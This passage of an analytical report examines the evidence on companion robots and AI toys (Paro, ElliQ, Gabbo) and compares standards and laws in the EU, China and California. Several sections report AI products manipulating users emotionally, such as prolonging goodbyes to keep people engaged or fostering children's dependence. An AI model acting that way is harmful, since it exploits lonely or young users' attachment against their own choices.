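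These results warrant caution because no group went without Paro, the two groups started at very different levels, and the pandemic ended recruitment well short of the planned 147 people. The staff who gave the ratings also knew how often participants saw Paro. Paro's inventor, Takanori Shibata, is a co-author, though he took no part in choosing the homes or in collecting or analysing the data.

Together, the trials support using Paro for short periods of interest and enjoyment. They do not show that it calms people better than a soft toy, or that it has any lasting effect. Moyle and colleagues conclude that a care home with little money may do well with a soft toy, and that homes should use Paro when staff are busy elsewhere, not to replace staff.

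### ElliQ and older people living alone

Nobody has published a randomised trial of ElliQ. The published evaluations are surveys of people who already have the robot:

| Evaluation | Who answered | Control group | Who ran it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 programmes in the US and Canada | 173 of the 278 users approached | None | Mainly the company | 80% felt less lonely when the robot was with them |
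| New York State | 107 users | None | The State Office for the Aging | 95% reported less loneliness |
| Washington State | Users in a pilot that began with 20 robots | None reported | A local public agency | 95% reported less loneliness |

The first row comes from *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024). Elizabeth Broadbent, a health psychologist at the University of Auckland, wrote it with a team that included the chief executive of ElliQ's maker, and she told The Robot Report that the study was "primarily run by the company itself". Participants had to have used ElliQ for at least 30 days, and those who answered had used it on more days than those who did not. Both facts probably make the results look better than they would for everyone who received a robot.

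ElliQ asked the survey questions itself, which may also have made the answers more favourable. Many users in earlier tests had come to consider the robot a friend, and people who see it that way may be reluctant to tell it that it has made no difference.

New York's 95% figure is the share of users who reported feeling less lonely. It does not measure how much less lonely they felt, so the "95% reduction in loneliness" that Broadbent and colleagues repeat is a misreading. Some of the 107 New Yorkers were also among the 173 people in the larger survey, so the two results are not independent.

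The Daily World's *AI companions still available* reports that the Olympic Area Agency on Aging in Washington bought 20 robots for people over 60 in two rural counties. Intuition Robotics publicised the results in a press release, *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026). Besides the 95 per cent, the company reports that 43 per cent of participants said the robot made them feel safer, less lonely and less anxious. It does not explain how the two figures relate to each other. No whole number of people out of 20 comes to 43 per cent, so the same 20 people cannot have answered every question.

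The release also reports an average of 60 interactions a day, or about 22,000 a year, and 275 health and wellness activities a year. If the two counts are comparable, users did roughly one such activity for every 80 interactions. The rest may have been jokes, music and weather reports, which can provide companionship, but the organisers of a health programme might have expected a higher share of health activities.

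Public funding has followed these results. In March 2026 Washington became the first state to allow Medicaid reimbursement for ElliQ, according to Pluribus News' *As America's population ages, states are looking to AI*, while Wisconsin, Florida and New York supply it to selected groups through Medicaid or their departments for older people. Washington did not cap how many eligible people can have one. Dor Skuler, chief executive of Intuition Robotics, told Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ in Washington* that the pilot's success led the state to create the billing codes. But Washington's scheme also covers adults with physical, intellectual or developmental disabilities, some decades younger than anyone in the pilot.

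A state does not need perfect evidence to pay for something fairly cheap that people enjoy. Skuler argues that the robot would be worthwhile even if it gave someone one more year of independence, and a year's subscription does cost far less than a year in a nursing home. But no published study shows that ElliQ delays anyone's move into a nursing home.

New York could have tested, at little extra cost, whether its companion robots benefited their users. Fortune reported in September 2023 that the state had delivered just over 300 of a planned 834 robots. If officials had chosen at random who received one first, the people still waiting would have been a control group.

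Many people who keep an ElliQ probably like it and feel less alone with it in the room. Nobody yet knows how much it reduces loneliness, for how long, or whether a weekly telephone call from a volunteer would help more. Broadbent and colleagues themselves call for randomised trials against other treatments for loneliness, and Berlinger and colleagues note that there are no long-term datasets on older adults' use of AI tools.

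Research on robots with newer software has not filled the gap in evidence about benefits. *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people* (Satake, 2026) describes a study in Britain and Japan that combined focus groups with trials at home. The study examined whether people found such a robot acceptable, not whether it made them less lonely.

### Young children and talking toys

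Researchers have barely begun to study whether AI toys benefit young children. A University of Cambridge team looked for earlier studies of AI toys and early development and found seven, all published between 2019 and 2022, before toys ran on today's language models. Only one of the toys studied, a reading companion called Luka, is on sale. Yet companies sold an estimated 22 million AI toys in 2025, according to Spichak's *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (2026), a news report in a medical journal.

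The Cambridge team then watched 14 children and their parents play with Gabbo, a soft toy that holds conversations. Gabbo could not always tell a parent's voice from a child's, so parents and children struggled to play with it together. It was also poor at pretending. When a child told Gabbo it was time to go to sleep, the toy replied that it did not sleep.

When a five-year-old told the toy Gabbo "I love you", it answered, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." The reply does not claim a feeling the toy lacks, but no sensible adult would talk to a small child like that. Campaign groups have criticised other toys for the opposite fault, clinging to children.

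The study had 14 children and no comparison group, so it can show what goes wrong in play but not whether the toy helps or harms development. To learn that, researchers would have to follow many more children for months, give some of them an ordinary toy instead, and measure all the children's language and friendships. Emily Goodacre, the developmental psychologist who co-wrote the study, reports that some educators thought the interactivity could be useful but worried about children forming a relationship with the toy.

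Reading aloud to a robot is one possible use with better support. Dana Suskind, a surgeon who studies early language, told Spichak that children who are anxious about reading aloud find it easier with a robot. She added that they still have to learn to read in front of people.

Researchers have studied relationships least. Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026), in *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships*, describe a review of more than 30 policy documents and reports on children and AI, in which only about 5 per cent of the research dealt with attachment or how relationships form. They also describe a toy that told a five-year-old to find a charger when its battery ran low. The child began searching the house alone because the toy had not suggested asking a grown-up.

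### Robots as wellbeing coaches

A robotic wellbeing coach leads a person through short exercises, such as mindfulness or recalling good things that have happened. In an early deployment, Sooyeon Jeong and colleagues (2020) put one in the rooms of 35 American students, whose mood and wellbeing improved over the sessions. The study had no control group, so the improvement could have come from the exercises, the attention or a stressful period ending.

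Newer work has begun to isolate what the robot adds. *Who Owns The Robot?* (Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Sayis and Gunes in which people did a wellbeing exercise with either a robot or a smart speaker. People's mood improved with the robot but not with the speaker, and they told the robot more about themselves. This is some evidence that having a body matters. But a better mood after one exercise doesn't show that mental health has improved, and confiding more is a benefit only if the listener can be trusted. The paper also cites a study in which people told a robot more when they were stressed, lonely or low.

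In their own study, they asked 22 people what worried them about such coaches, but did not test whether the coaches work. The participants were visitors to a science festival, women in computer science and humanities researchers. They worried more about emotional harm than physical injury. One noted that a user's affection would not be returned, and another thought it would be disappointing to have to explain who you are to a robot that had supported you before.

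Axelsson and colleagues also note that people rarely use robots of this kind outside the laboratory. The evidence so far therefore supports short-term gains in mood, mostly among volunteers who were not selected for being unwell. It gives no reason to offer someone with depression a robot instead of treatment.

### More human contact, or less?

ElliQ's makers promise to put human connection first. On the only relevant question in their survey, 56 per cent of the 173 users agreed that the robot helped them connect with other people. Eighty per cent felt less lonely when it was with them, so at least 24 per cent felt less lonely but did not agree that it helped them connect with others. That isn't a failure for a widow whose friends have died. But the survey did not count calls or visits, so it cannot show whether some users were seeing fewer people than before.

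Robots can bring people together by giving them something to talk about. *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics* summarises a study in which 30 residents of a Japanese home spent time with either Paro or a stuffed lion. Residents talked more to Paro than to the lion, but both groups interacted more with staff. The lion apparently prompted conversation too, so the benefit may come from any cuddly object that somebody brings into the room.

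Whether a robot replaces people depends largely on what would have happened without it. Joan loses no company to the robot if she would otherwise have spent the day alone, but she does if Claire reads an update from it and decides not to ring. Intuition Robotics says that its app for carers leaves families free to enjoy time together instead of dealing with routine tasks. That could easily happen, but a routine task such as asking about the tablets may be why Claire rings, and her mother may enjoy the conversation that follows.

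Public agencies can cause the same loss on a larger scale. The company describes ElliQ as a complement to in-home care and as a way to relieve the shortage of carers. Both can be true while the hours of human care stay the same. To show whether they do, Washington could publish how many hours of home care it approves for people with the robot and for similar people without it.

### Whether robots save carers' work

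Care robots shift some work to other people, although supporters often claim that they reduce staff workload as well as making residents feel better. Broadbent and colleagues found that ElliQ programmes need telephone support and technicians who can visit homes. Family doctors had no time to read detailed daily reports on dozens of patients, so the team designed a weekly summary and wants doctors to be paid for reading it. *Interaction with ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Companion Robot among Older People* (Kang, Kim and Pelish, 2026) recommends continuing contact between users, local agencies and the manufacturer, which also takes time.

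For his book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright spent months observing how work changed in a Japanese care home that was trying out three machines: Paro, the humanoid Pepper, and Hug, which helps lift people. Staff gave up on Hug within days because wheeling it from room to room took too long and left them less time with residents.

Paro was more popular, but staff had to supervise its use. One resident tried to strip off its fur, and another became so attached that she would not eat or go to bed without it. Staff also had to move, charge and clean the home's robots, explain them to residents and put them away. Wright concludes that the robots created more work than they saved, and he fears that carers could end up as poorly paid attendants to robots.

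This was one home with early machines, and its staff were still learning to use them. Hug's failure is also weak evidence about companion robots. But the Paro trials do not contradict Wright on labour, because in Australia researchers carried the seals round, and in Japan Inoue and colleagues measured how burdensome staff found residents' symptoms rather than how many minutes they worked. Inoue and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that robots do more good when carers join in, so a home that uses Paro to free its staff for other work may lose part of the benefit.

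The robot Pepper was meant to lead exercises in the afternoon, when a care worker might otherwise have been singing karaoke or chatting with residents. Residents would not follow the robot on its own, so a care worker had to stand beside it, repeating its instructions and copying its movements.

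## Standards and laws that set values for all designs

A care home or family that buys a robot mostly has to accept the values its maker chose. Standards and laws take some of those choices away from both makers and buyers. From January 2027, for example, California bans companies from selling teddy bears that contain companion chatbots, even if the bears are carefully built and parents want them.

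Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. A care home could refuse to buy any robot that does not meet a particular standard. In the European Union, authorities presume that a product meets the matching legal requirements if it follows a standard that the European Commission has officially listed.

### Standards for safety, ethics and empathy

| Standard | Current edition | What a maker does | Value it favours |
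|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | 2014 (revision in final draft in June 2026) | Finds physical hazards, reduces them and tests the result | Bodily safety |
| BS 8611 | 2023 | Does the same for ethical hazards, such as deception | Psychological and social well-being |
| IEEE 7000 | 2021 | Asks stakeholders about their values, ranks these and turns them into requirements | None fixed in advance |
| IEEE 7014 | 2024 | Examines the ethics of how a system reads or simulates emotions | Care with people's feelings |

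Under ISO 13482, a team lists the ways its robot could hurt someone, for instance by tipping over, trapping a finger or overheating while it charges. The team removes the hazards it can, adds protection such as an emergency stop, and warns users about the rest. The 2014 edition covers "personal care robots" and the revision covers "service robots", according to *Robotics* (2024), a page from the German standards body DIN. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes the revision as applying to both personal and professional uses.

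ISO 13482 has little bearing on the robots most likely to form relationships with people. The 2014 edition excludes robot toys, so it doesn't cover Miko 3 as a playmate. ISS, the Serbian standards body, notes that the revision is not intended for medical applications, so it would not cover Paro where Paro is sold as a medical device. ElliQ sits on a table and poses little risk of crushing anyone. Passing every test in the standard would not prevent a robot from telling Claire about all her mother's bad nights.

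BS 8611, a British guide, deals with this gap by extending the engineer's idea of hazards to include ethical ones. BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), which describes the first edition, explains that ethical hazards are broader than physical ones, and that most physical hazards also cause fear and stress. The first edition listed deception, loss of privacy and addiction to robots among the ethical hazards. The current edition, described in BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023), covers a robot's whole lifecycle.

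Suppose the makers of Joan's robot suspect that she will ring her friends less often once she has it. Using BS 8611, they would estimate how likely and how serious this is, change the design (perhaps by having the robot suggest calls), check whether the change works, and tell buyers about any remaining risk. This is a sensible way to make engineers take loneliness as seriously as a physical hazard such as an overheating battery. But the team has to make a moral judgement about how much a lost friendship matters, which it can't measure as it would a battery's temperature. BS 8611 also offers guidance rather than requirements that a maker could fail to meet.

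IEEE 7000 is the closest of the four to value sensitive design. A team describes how people will use the system, asks stakeholders which values it affects, and prompts them to think about consequences, duties and character. The team then ranks the values, derives requirements from them, and records which value each requirement comes from. Because the standard sets only the procedure, two companies could follow it faithfully and reach different results. One could send Claire nightly reports for the sake of safety and the other could send none for the sake of privacy, though either company's record would show Joan the reason.

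IEEE 7014 covers "emulated empathy", in which a system detects, responds to or simulates feelings, so it applies directly to a robot that droops when its user leaves. A team following the standard would have to consider the purpose of the droop and how it might affect a lonely user. The standard is voluntary, however, so companies can ignore it.

### The European Union: manipulation that causes serious harm

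The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who sells an AI system in the EU. Since February 2025 it has banned two practices that a companion robot might involve: using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and exploiting a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

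Both bans apply only if the practice materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban on manipulation also requires that the practice appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise would not have. Regulators do not have to prove that the company intended this effect.

In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission said that an AI toy would be illegal if it offered children digital rewards and praise for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. The Commission also warned that systems which simulate affection can foster unhealthy attachment in children and distort their understanding of human relationships. By contrast, it would allow a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people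 stop smoking, since the stress of giving up is not significant harm. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which have final authority to interpret the Act.

The harm threshold leaves much ordinary pressure legal. If a robot like Miko 3 says it will be sad if a child leaves, and she stays indoors for another ten minutes, she has not suffered significant harm. Harm can build up over time, and a regulator might reach a different view of a toy that had kept a child from her friends for a year. The regulator would need evidence about attachment that researchers have barely begun to collect.

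The smoking example is also hard to reconcile with respect for autonomy. A smoker who never agreed to subliminal persuasion may be healthier for it, but it has still bypassed her judgement. The Act's bans protect people from the harmful results of manipulation more than from manipulation itself.

The Act also requires companions and chatbots to disclose that they are not human, starting on 2 August 2026 according to *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* (Duball, 2026). The duty does not apply where this is already obvious, as it usually would be to an adult facing a talking lamp. The section "Whether simulated feelings deceive" discusses whether disclosure changes how people feel.

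European data protection law may have more immediate force. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, reports that Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind the companion chatbot Replika €5 million. It also reports that some members of the European Parliament want to classify AI companions as "high-risk", which would bring stricter duties.

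The EU has adopted a new toy safety regulation that will apply from August 2030. It requires manufacturers to assess the risks that digital toys pose to children's mental health, as well as the risks of choking and poisoning. A company can still sell a talking toy if it can show that the toy is safe. The regulation's effect will depend largely on what evidence is accepted, because there is no established test for whether a talking toy makes it harder for a child to make friends, as there is for whether a small part fits in a child's throat.

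### China: dependence as a risk in itself

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. Five government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued them. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) links the measures to fears that always-available, endlessly patient companions will make people less able to handle real relationships. It cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which more than a fifth preferred AI as their only conversation partner.

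The Measures go much further than a duty to disclose. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the duties article by article:

- **Dependence:** providers may not aim to replace real social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. If a user seems too dependent, they must remind her prominently that she is dealing with AI.
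- **Leaving:** when a user asks to stop, the service must stop promptly and may not hold her back by continuing the conversation.
- **Minors:** nobody may offer them a virtual relative or partner. Other companion services for under-14s need a guardian's consent, and there must be a "minor mode" with time limits and parental controls.
- **Older users:** providers must guide them in healthy use, display risks prominently and answer their requests for help promptly.
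- **Crises:** if a user shows extreme emotion, the service must calm her and encourage her to seek help. If her life is in danger, the provider must step in and contact her guardian or emergency contact.

Under the Measures, providers also may not pass users' conversations to third parties without consent unless the law allows it, and they must let users copy and delete those conversations. If Joan lived in China, her robot's maker could not send Claire a transcript just because Claire paid the bill.

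The rule about leaving is the most direct answer yet to the attempts to prolong goodbyes described in "Attachment and emotional manipulation". It does not require proof of harm. A robot that promised "one more thing" after its user had asked it to stop would break the rule even if she stayed for only a minute and a half and enjoyed it. It is less clear whether an ordinary "goodbye" counts as asking to stop, or whether the user must give a recognised command.

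Other duties fit phones better than robots. Providers must remind every user of the time after each two hours of continuous use. A phone session has a beginning and an end, but a robot may stand in the kitchen all day and exchange a few words every half hour. Users in New York's ElliQ programme averaged far less than two hours of use a day, so many of them might never hear a reminder, even if they became very attached to the robot.

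The central ban on inducing dependence can also be read in two ways, and companies need to know which one the regulator will adopt. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) prints an English version in which providers must not excessively cater to users, induce dependence "or" undermine their real relationships. On that reading, flattery alone could be illegal. A Japanese law firm's full translation, シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), treats these as parts of a single offence, in which a provider panders to the user, thereby makes her dependent, and damages her relationships. A robot that is merely too agreeable would then be legal.

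### Whether robots fall within the Chinese rules

The Measures apply to AI services that imitate a natural person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction to the public in China. The Measures do not mention robots. The draft published by the Cyberspace Administration in December 2025 covered "products or services" (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025), but the final text refers only to services.

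That change probably does not exempt talking robots. The text covers emotional interaction through sound, images and other forms, whatever device carries it. A robot like ElliQ is a product, but it also provides such a service because its conversation depends on the company's software and servers. Paro is probably outside the rules because it imitates a seal and not a person. A robot that works entirely offline after a single sale would be a harder case. A tutoring robot is exempt only if it does not also offer continuing emotional interaction, so the maker of a robot like Miko 3 could not avoid the rules by calling it educational while it tells children how much it likes them.

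Chinese commentators generally assume that toys are covered. The Han Kun lawyers give children's companion toys as their typical example of emotional AI with a body. They think a lifelike companion robot for older people could fall under several sets of rules, including China's new ethics reviews for AI that strongly affects people's emotions. In their view, a body adds a risk of physical injury and the constant recording of private rooms, but it does not necessarily make emotional influence stronger, since a voice or text on its own leaves more to the imagination. Torras, by contrast, thinks physical presence makes a robot more persuasive. Even if Torras were wrong, the injury risk and the recording would justify separate safety and privacy rules.

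Two days after the Measures took effect, the Chinese news outlet Jiemian (界面) reported in *给AI玩具拟人化互动划红线，业内期待在实践中强化可行性* (2026) that most AI toys for minors on the market did not yet comply. Jiemian also described the bans as hard to define and noted that the Measures do not make clear who is responsible for particular tasks. This is a problem when one company makes the toy, another supplies the language model and a third runs the app. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, by the legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), proposes separate duties for direct and indirect providers.

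The fines are small. The maximum, for a violation that endangers life or health and has harmful consequences, is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), roughly what 170 Miko Max subscribers pay in a year. The power to shut a service down matters much more, and large companies acted before anyone used it. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) reports that Doubao and Qwen, the country's two biggest AI apps, closed their customised AI characters on the day the Measures took effect, about ten days after announcing it. Some users had modelled these characters on dead relatives or partners.

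The Measures allow companionship for adults, so they did not require those closures. The companies seem to have decided that removing the characters was safer than guessing where the limit lay. As a result, some of the people who depended most on their companions lost them, although the rule was meant to protect people from dependence. Smaller apps kept operating, so users could move to a company with fewer safeguards.

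The Measures also impose the state's values by requiring services and training data to respect "socialist core values" and prohibiting content that harms the nation's honour. A robot that complies would not manipulate its user when she says goodbye, but it would also avoid political conversations she might want to have, so rules that limit a company's choices can limit the user's too.

### California: disclosure for chatbots, a ban for toys

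California has adopted two very different approaches. SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, relies mainly on disclosure. The operator must tell a user that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide or self-harm. According to *SB 867* (2026), an official analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an operator that knows a user is a minor must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images or urging sexual conduct.

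SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and can meet social needs and sustain a relationship across several conversations. An ordinary smart speaker is exempt, but ElliQ would probably qualify, since it remembers its users and its maker sells it as a companion. The law would still do little for Joan. Nobody would mistake her robot for a person, so its maker would not have to notify her that it isn't one, and the law does not limit how strongly the robot may encourage an adult to keep talking.

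SB 867 bars anyone from making or selling a toy that includes a companion chatbot (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026). It defines a toy as any physical product that a company designs, markets or makes for children under 16 to play with. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026, after the Senate had passed it unanimously and the Assembly by 74 votes to 1. The ban lapses on 1 January 2031.

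State senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, calls it a pause. In the press release *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, he argues that parents rely on safety law when they buy toys, and that lawmakers need time to extend it to AI toys. The release cites tests in which toys discussed sex and told researchers where to find knives and matches. Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored the bill, adds that young children may follow a talking machine's advice because they believe it has knowledge and authority. The American Academy of Pediatrics in California wrote that children "should not be the testing ground for unregulated AI companionship products".

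The free-market Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) objects that the ban treats a toy with good filters and parental controls the same as one with none, and that manufacturers have no reason to compete on safety if "no level of safety makes their product legal to sell". The foundation also expects it to postpone the problem, because lawmakers will have learned little about how to regulate these toys by the time the ban ends.

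The objection is a strong one, because a toy running the same software as Flourish, the app that never tried to keep users from leaving, would be illegal. If the law counts a robot like Moxie as a toy, a shy child who might have practised conversation with it loses that chance.

But neither side has good evidence that the toys help or harm young children's development. The ban means families go without a product that might have been useful, while allowing the toys would expose children to unknown effects. Going a few years without a talking bear seems the smaller loss, particularly since a child can still have an ordinary one. That argument holds only if researchers use the time to study the toys. They could run controlled trials with parents' consent, although a maker might first want to know whether supplying toys for a trial breaks the ban. Europe's new regulation will have applied for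 only five months when California's ban ends, which is too short a time to learn much from it.

Legislators narrowed the bill in response to some of the criticism. The version that the Reason Foundation and the Assembly committee examined covered under-18s, while the final law covers only under-16s. It also specifies a physical product, which excludes tutoring software. However, the final text omits the word "knowingly", which the California Retailers Association had requested to protect shops that did not realise a toy was banned.

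The definition of a companion chatbot is open to dispute. Miko 3 had a poor memory in PIRG's tests, so its maker might claim that it cannot sustain a relationship. Another company could delete a toy's memory each night to stay within the law. That might make children less attached to the toy, but the toy could still tell a child every afternoon that it would be sad if she left.

The oddest result is that a ten-year-old cannot buy a stuffed dinosaur that talks like a friend, but SB 243 lets a companion app on a tablet say the same things to her, with a reminder every three hours if the operator knows her age. Padilla could reply that parents no longer see an app as being as safe as a soft toy. That is a reason for stricter rules on toys, but it does not explain such a large difference.

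### Disclosure, limits and prohibition compared

| Law | Main approach | What adults get | What children get |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disclosure, and a ban on seriously harmful manipulation | Both protections, with more for people who are vulnerable through age, disability or poverty | The same, with age counting as a vulnerability |
| China's Measures | Limits on design and use | Easy exit, reminders, crisis response | These, plus no virtual relatives or partners, and parental controls |
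| California's SB 243 | Disclosure and a suicide procedure | Notice if they might be misled | Notice in every case, breaks and limits on sexual content |
| California's SB 867 | Prohibition | Nothing | No companion chatbots in toys for under-16s |

Disclosure gives the most weight to the user's freedom to decide and costs companies the least. It works best for adults who can act on what they learn, and worst for small children and people with dementia. Limits on use protect people who know the facts but find it hard to stop using a robot. Prohibition protects even children whose parents never read a warning, but it removes good products along with bad ones.

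The approaches can differ on whether a robot may say a given sentence. Suppose a robot replies to "I'm going now" with "Wait, I have a secret to tell you". The EU would probably allow this unless serious harm was likely. China would prohibit it if the user had asked to stop. In California it would be legal for Joan's robot and for a child's app, but a toy that could hold such a conversation might be illegal whatever it said. Just Security reports that laws in Oregon and Washington, both effective from January 2027, will restrict tactics such as messages that simulate abandonment, but only for minors. Washington's Medicaid programme pays for ElliQ, a companion for older adults, who will not have this protection.

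### When protecting adults becomes paternalism

The Chinese and American rules differ partly in philosophy. 辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, a comparison based on China's draft, describes the American approach as letting adults decide what kind of artificial relationship they want, with legal intervention mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm. The Chinese approach assumes that users are vulnerable and that their relationships with other people also need protecting. Just Security favours moving American law partway towards the Chinese approach by treating emotional dependence as a risk at every age.

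A rule can protect adults without being paternalistic. A law that makes the robot stop talking when Joan says goodbye helps her do what she has already decided to do. The same is true of a ban on secretly using her loneliness to sell her a subscription. Both rules restrict the company's conduct and leave Joan's options unchanged, so even someone who dislikes paternalism can support them.

A two-hour reminder interferes only a little with an adult user. She may find it useful, or it may interrupt a conversation she values. The reminder would be easy to defend if she could turn it off, but the Chinese text does not give adults that choice. Closing a companion that a competent adult wants to keep is far more serious. A widow who talks each evening to an imitation of her husband, and knows what it is, may be spending her time badly or grieving in a way that suits her, and a distant regulator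 is poorly placed to know which.

Protecting Joan from a robot that affects her feelings can also mean monitoring those feelings more closely, which reduces her privacy. A company can remind users who have become too dependent only if it looks for signs of dependence. For a home robot, that means analysing what Joan says, how often she says it and how she sounds. A company can follow a rule about goodbyes without this analysis, which is another reason to prefer such a rule.

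Age is a poor guide to who needs this protection. Joan is 82 and can judge a sales pitch well, while a man of 45 may be unable to for months after his wife's death. Dong and Wang, who criticised the Measures' definitions, want the law to take account of people's mental state as well as their age. This would fit people's needs better, but a company would have to assess its customers' mental state, and it might get this wrong or use the findings to sell to them.

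The duty to call for help is the hardest to classify. Draper and Sorell's focus groups mostly wanted a robot to report a fall even against the user's wishes, so they would probably support China's requirement to contact somebody when a life is in danger. But the duty also applies when a user faces or has suffered a major financial loss. If Louis, the poker player in those discussions, lost heavily, his robot might have to tell someone. The participants might well have objected to this, since they were more tolerant of his gambling than of unreported falls.

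The effect of this rule depends largely on who receives the call. The Measures require users to give providers necessary information, such as a guardian or an emergency contact, but do not require the contact to be a relative. A competent adult who cannot refuse the rule could therefore keep some control by choosing the contact, as Joan could by naming Peter if the rule applied to her.
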